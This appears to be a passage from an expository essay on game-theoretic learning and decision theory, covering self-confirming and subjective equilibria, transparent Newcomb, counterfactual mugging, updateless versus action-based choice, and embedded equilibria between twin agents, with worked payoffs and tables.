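The two beliefs can't both be true. If the incumbent would defend the east with probability $q$, the eastern firm gains by entering when

$$2(1-q) - q > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and the western firm gains by entering when $q > \tfrac{1}{3}$. Every value of $q$ satisfies at least one of these conditions, so the firms do not both stay out in any Nash equilibrium.

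Levine and Fudenberg looked for conditions under which this cannot happen. They claimed that a requirement called consistency, together with other restrictions on beliefs, ensures that a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Seventeen years later, Kamada (2010) gave a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*. In a different approach by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict responses off the path. In the original entry game, an entrant that knows the incumbent's payoffs can work out that the incumbent would accommodate.

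Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether players would learn to correct such mistakes. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) shows that players in a repeated game eventually predict its future course accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use. *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* calls the resulting situation a subjective equilibrium. Each player responds optimally to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. If players see all of one another's actions, their behaviour is then close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

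Visible actions matter because they show who left the actual path. Each player's expectations about what would follow its own departure therefore concern a different history. We can construct strategies that make all these expectations true: everyone follows the actual path, and if one player leaves it, the others respond as that player expected. Nobody gains by leaving, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium with the same visible behaviour. This construction fails in the example with two towns, because both firms' beliefs concern a single choice by an incumbent that can't tell them apart. It works in the original entry game, but by replacing an accommodating incumbent with one that would fight. The resulting Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

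The construction also requires players to know their own payoffs. *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) covers players who don't, including a lone gambler at a row of slot machines. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, where players may be wrong about their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Giving each player a dogmatic prior, like the one Leike and Hutter gave AIXI, is enough. Subjective equilibrium therefore does not constrain behaviour unless we restrict the players' beliefs.

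Even the positive result requires learners to have a grain of truth about one another, which is hard to achieve. Suppose player 1 considers a list of possible policies for player 2 and works out its own best policy. Player 2's list may not include that policy. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, and player 2's new best policy may be missing from player 1's list. Both lists have to contain the best policies that follow from them, and a reflective oracle is one way to arrange this.

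### A box that is full only for some agents

An entrant has to guess the incumbent's policy, but philosophers have studied a more extreme case in which a predictor reliably knows the agent's policy and arranges the world accordingly. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a small glass box and a large one, and may take either the large box or both. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it is empty.

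| If the large box is full | If it is empty | What the agent sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the large box | takes both | full | 1,000,000 |
| takes the large box | takes the large box | full | 1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes both | empty | 1,000 |
| takes both | takes the large box | empty | 0 |

The policies in the first and third rows both take both boxes when the large one is empty. That is the only history the third policy reaches, so according to the outcome-equivalence argument the two policies should have the same value, but their values differ by 999,000 dollars.

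The argument fails where it uses the same probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ for both policies. Here the probability that the large box is full is

$$\nu_\pi(\text{full}) = \pi(\text{take the large box} \mid \text{full}),$$

at least for deterministic policies. The agent's instruction for a history determines whether that history occurs. To restore the argument, we could count the choice of a whole policy as the agent's first action and let the predictor respond to that. But then two policies that differ only on unreached histories are two different actions, and the argument no longer gives a reason to ignore the difference.

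The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability $r$ whatever the agent's policy, the first policy in the table is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,r + 1{,}000\,(1-r)$ and the third is worth $1{,}001{,}000\,(1-r) + 1{,}000\,r$. The first is better whenever $r$ exceeds about 50.03 per cent.

### Paying for the other side of a coin

In transparent Newcomb, an agent that leaves the small box behind still gets a million dollars. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case where the agent gives up money and gets nothing in return. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and now asks the agent for 100 dollars. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 on tails. The agent's answer affects nothing else.

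Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once Omega has asked, paying loses 100 dollars and refusing loses nothing.

Both policies face the request half the time, so in a fixed environment, a policy that is optimal from the start would also act optimally after the request. Here, replacing payment with refusal saves 100 dollars on tails, which adds 50 to the value from the start, but it also loses 10,000 on heads, which subtracts 5,000. The proof for fixed environments assumed that changing what a policy does after one history leaves all other histories unchanged, which is false when a predictor responds to what the agent would do.

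### Choosing a policy or choosing an action

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent finds the policy that is best by its original beliefs and follows it whatever it sees. It therefore leaves the small box behind when the large one is full, and pays Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is based on the idea that an accurate predictor must in effect carry out the agent's own calculation to forecast its choice. The agent should therefore choose as if it were setting the result of that calculation everywhere it occurs. Applied to whole policies, this theory gives the same answers as Dai's.

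The opposing view is that an agent should take the best action available at each history, given what it now knows. If it can see a million dollars in the box, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Paying after the coin has landed tails can't change the outcome of the toss.

Supporters of policy choice point out that such an agent disagrees with its earlier self. Before the toss, it would pay up to 4,950 dollars for a device that forced it to hand over the 100. An updateless agent acts as if it already had the device, so it gets the same benefit without paying for one. Opponents accept that the device is worth buying, but deny that an agent without one has any reason to act as if it had. They hold that a predictor can make it profitable to be disposed to act irrationally, but that this does not make the act rational.

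Refusing to pay is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for 100 dollars, then pays 10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain 9,900 dollars, and one that always refuses gets nothing. But an agent that knows it would decide the same way in both cases can treat its payment now as settling the other case too, so it has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care what happens in that other case. If Omega asks for 200 dollars on one of the outcomes, the two decisions are no longer identical and this reason is weaker.

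Even a critic of policy choice might accept another reason to pay. Omega may forecast what the agent will do by simulating it, and the simulated agent would also believe that Omega was asking it for money. If the agent assigns probability $s$ to being the simulation, and cares about what the real agent receives, paying is worth $10{,}000\,s - 100\,(1-s)$. This is positive if $s$ is above about 1 per cent. An agent that knew Omega had used some other method would not have this reason to pay.

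The best policy also depends heavily on the agent's original beliefs. Suppose a second predictor gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet this predictor with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4{,}950\,(1-p)$ dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10{,}000\,p$ dollars. Refusing is better once $p$ exceeds about one third. An updateless agent that started with $p$ at one half would refuse Omega even after learning that it was dealing with Omega and that the second predictor didn't exist.

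Finding the best policy is also much harder than finding the best action. With ten actions and ten percepts, an agent that makes two decisions has one starting history and 100 histories after its first step, so it has $10^{101}$ deterministic policies. In a fixed environment, it can work backwards and choose the best action at each of the 101 histories separately. If a predictor may respond to any combination of what the agent would do at those histories, the agent can't divide the problem this way.

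The entry game also shows that "the best policy in advance" has a clear meaning only once we know who responds to whom. An incumbent that chooses its whole policy in advance would choose to fight if it expects the entrant to respond to that policy. An entrant that chooses its policy in advance would enter regardless if it expects the incumbent to respond. If the entrant enters and the incumbent fights, each gets −1.

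Much of the disagreement is about when the choice takes place. Someone who writes an agent's program before Omega tosses the coin should program it to pay, as long as Omega will examine the program. This is an ordinary calculation that an opponent of updateless reasoning can accept. The case for paying is much weaker for an agent that never had a chance to commit in advance and first hears of the coin after it has landed.

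### When a choice is evidence about others

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that choose an action at each history and count that choice as evidence. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same agent each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Whatever the other copy does, defecting earns 1 more, so both defect in the only Nash equilibrium. This reasoning holds the other copy's action fixed. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. A copy that learns its own action can infer that the other copy took the same one, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

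Meulemans and colleagues have the agent form beliefs about whole universes, each combining a policy for the agent with an environment that may contain other agents. If the agent gives extra weight to universes with similar agents, observing its own action changes what it expects the others to do. A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is optimal given its predictions and its beliefs assign the right probabilities to what actually happens.

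Since the copies always cooperate in this equilibrium, the agent has to predict what the other copy would do if it defected, an event with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues settle this with small probabilities, much as Selten used trembling hands. If both copies cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, then one copy's defection implies the other's, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is optimal. If instead each copy independently defects with probability $\varepsilon$, a defector almost certainly faces a cooperator, and defecting is worth nearly 3. Both sets of beliefs approach certainty that the copies will cooperate, and they differ only about an unreached history, but that difference determines whether the agents cooperate.

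In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents take these beliefs from one specified distribution over the universes that could exist, given how the agents are related. They use it whenever they consider an action that has probability zero. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does. If the shared distribution makes the agents' policies independent, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium. Cooperation between twins requires a distribution that links their policies.

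The agents don't have to know at the start that they are copies. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being its copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same collection. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this collection defects for the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the agent believes it is playing a copy with probability

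$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

and with these payoffs it cooperates once this exceeds one half. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $m_k$ falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over the first three rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.56 | cooperate |

From then on, both cooperate. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $m_k$ never fell below 0.15, the probability of a copy would stay below 0.43 and they would defect for ever. Meulemans and colleagues favour a large $\alpha$ because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones.

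They also show that an agent could reach the same cooperative behaviour by mistakenly believing that the environment copies its actions. Such an agent cooperates to make the other player cooperate. In a general environment, where actions may influence percepts directly, the subjective equilibria of agents that reason this way are mathematically the same as those of evidential agents.

An agent's choice gives it useful evidence about the other player's action only while that action is unknown, so evidential reasoning doesn't settle the earlier dispute in favour of policy choice. An agent that can see that the large box is full learns nothing more about its contents from its own decision, so it takes both boxes. For an agent that knows the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of a better outcome, so it doesn't pay.

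Exploration may not correct false beliefs here, and it can undermine true ones. Suppose both copies cooperate but take a random action one time in ten, independently of each other, so that each defects in 5 per cent of rounds. A copy earns 2.9 on average when it defects, because the other nearly always cooperates, and 1.9 when it cooperates. An agent that chose by these averages would switch to defection. Its copy would switch too, and each would then earn about 1.1 when it defected. The random trials measured only accidental defections, which the copy doesn't share. They give no information about the results of choosing to defect, because the copy would make that choice too.
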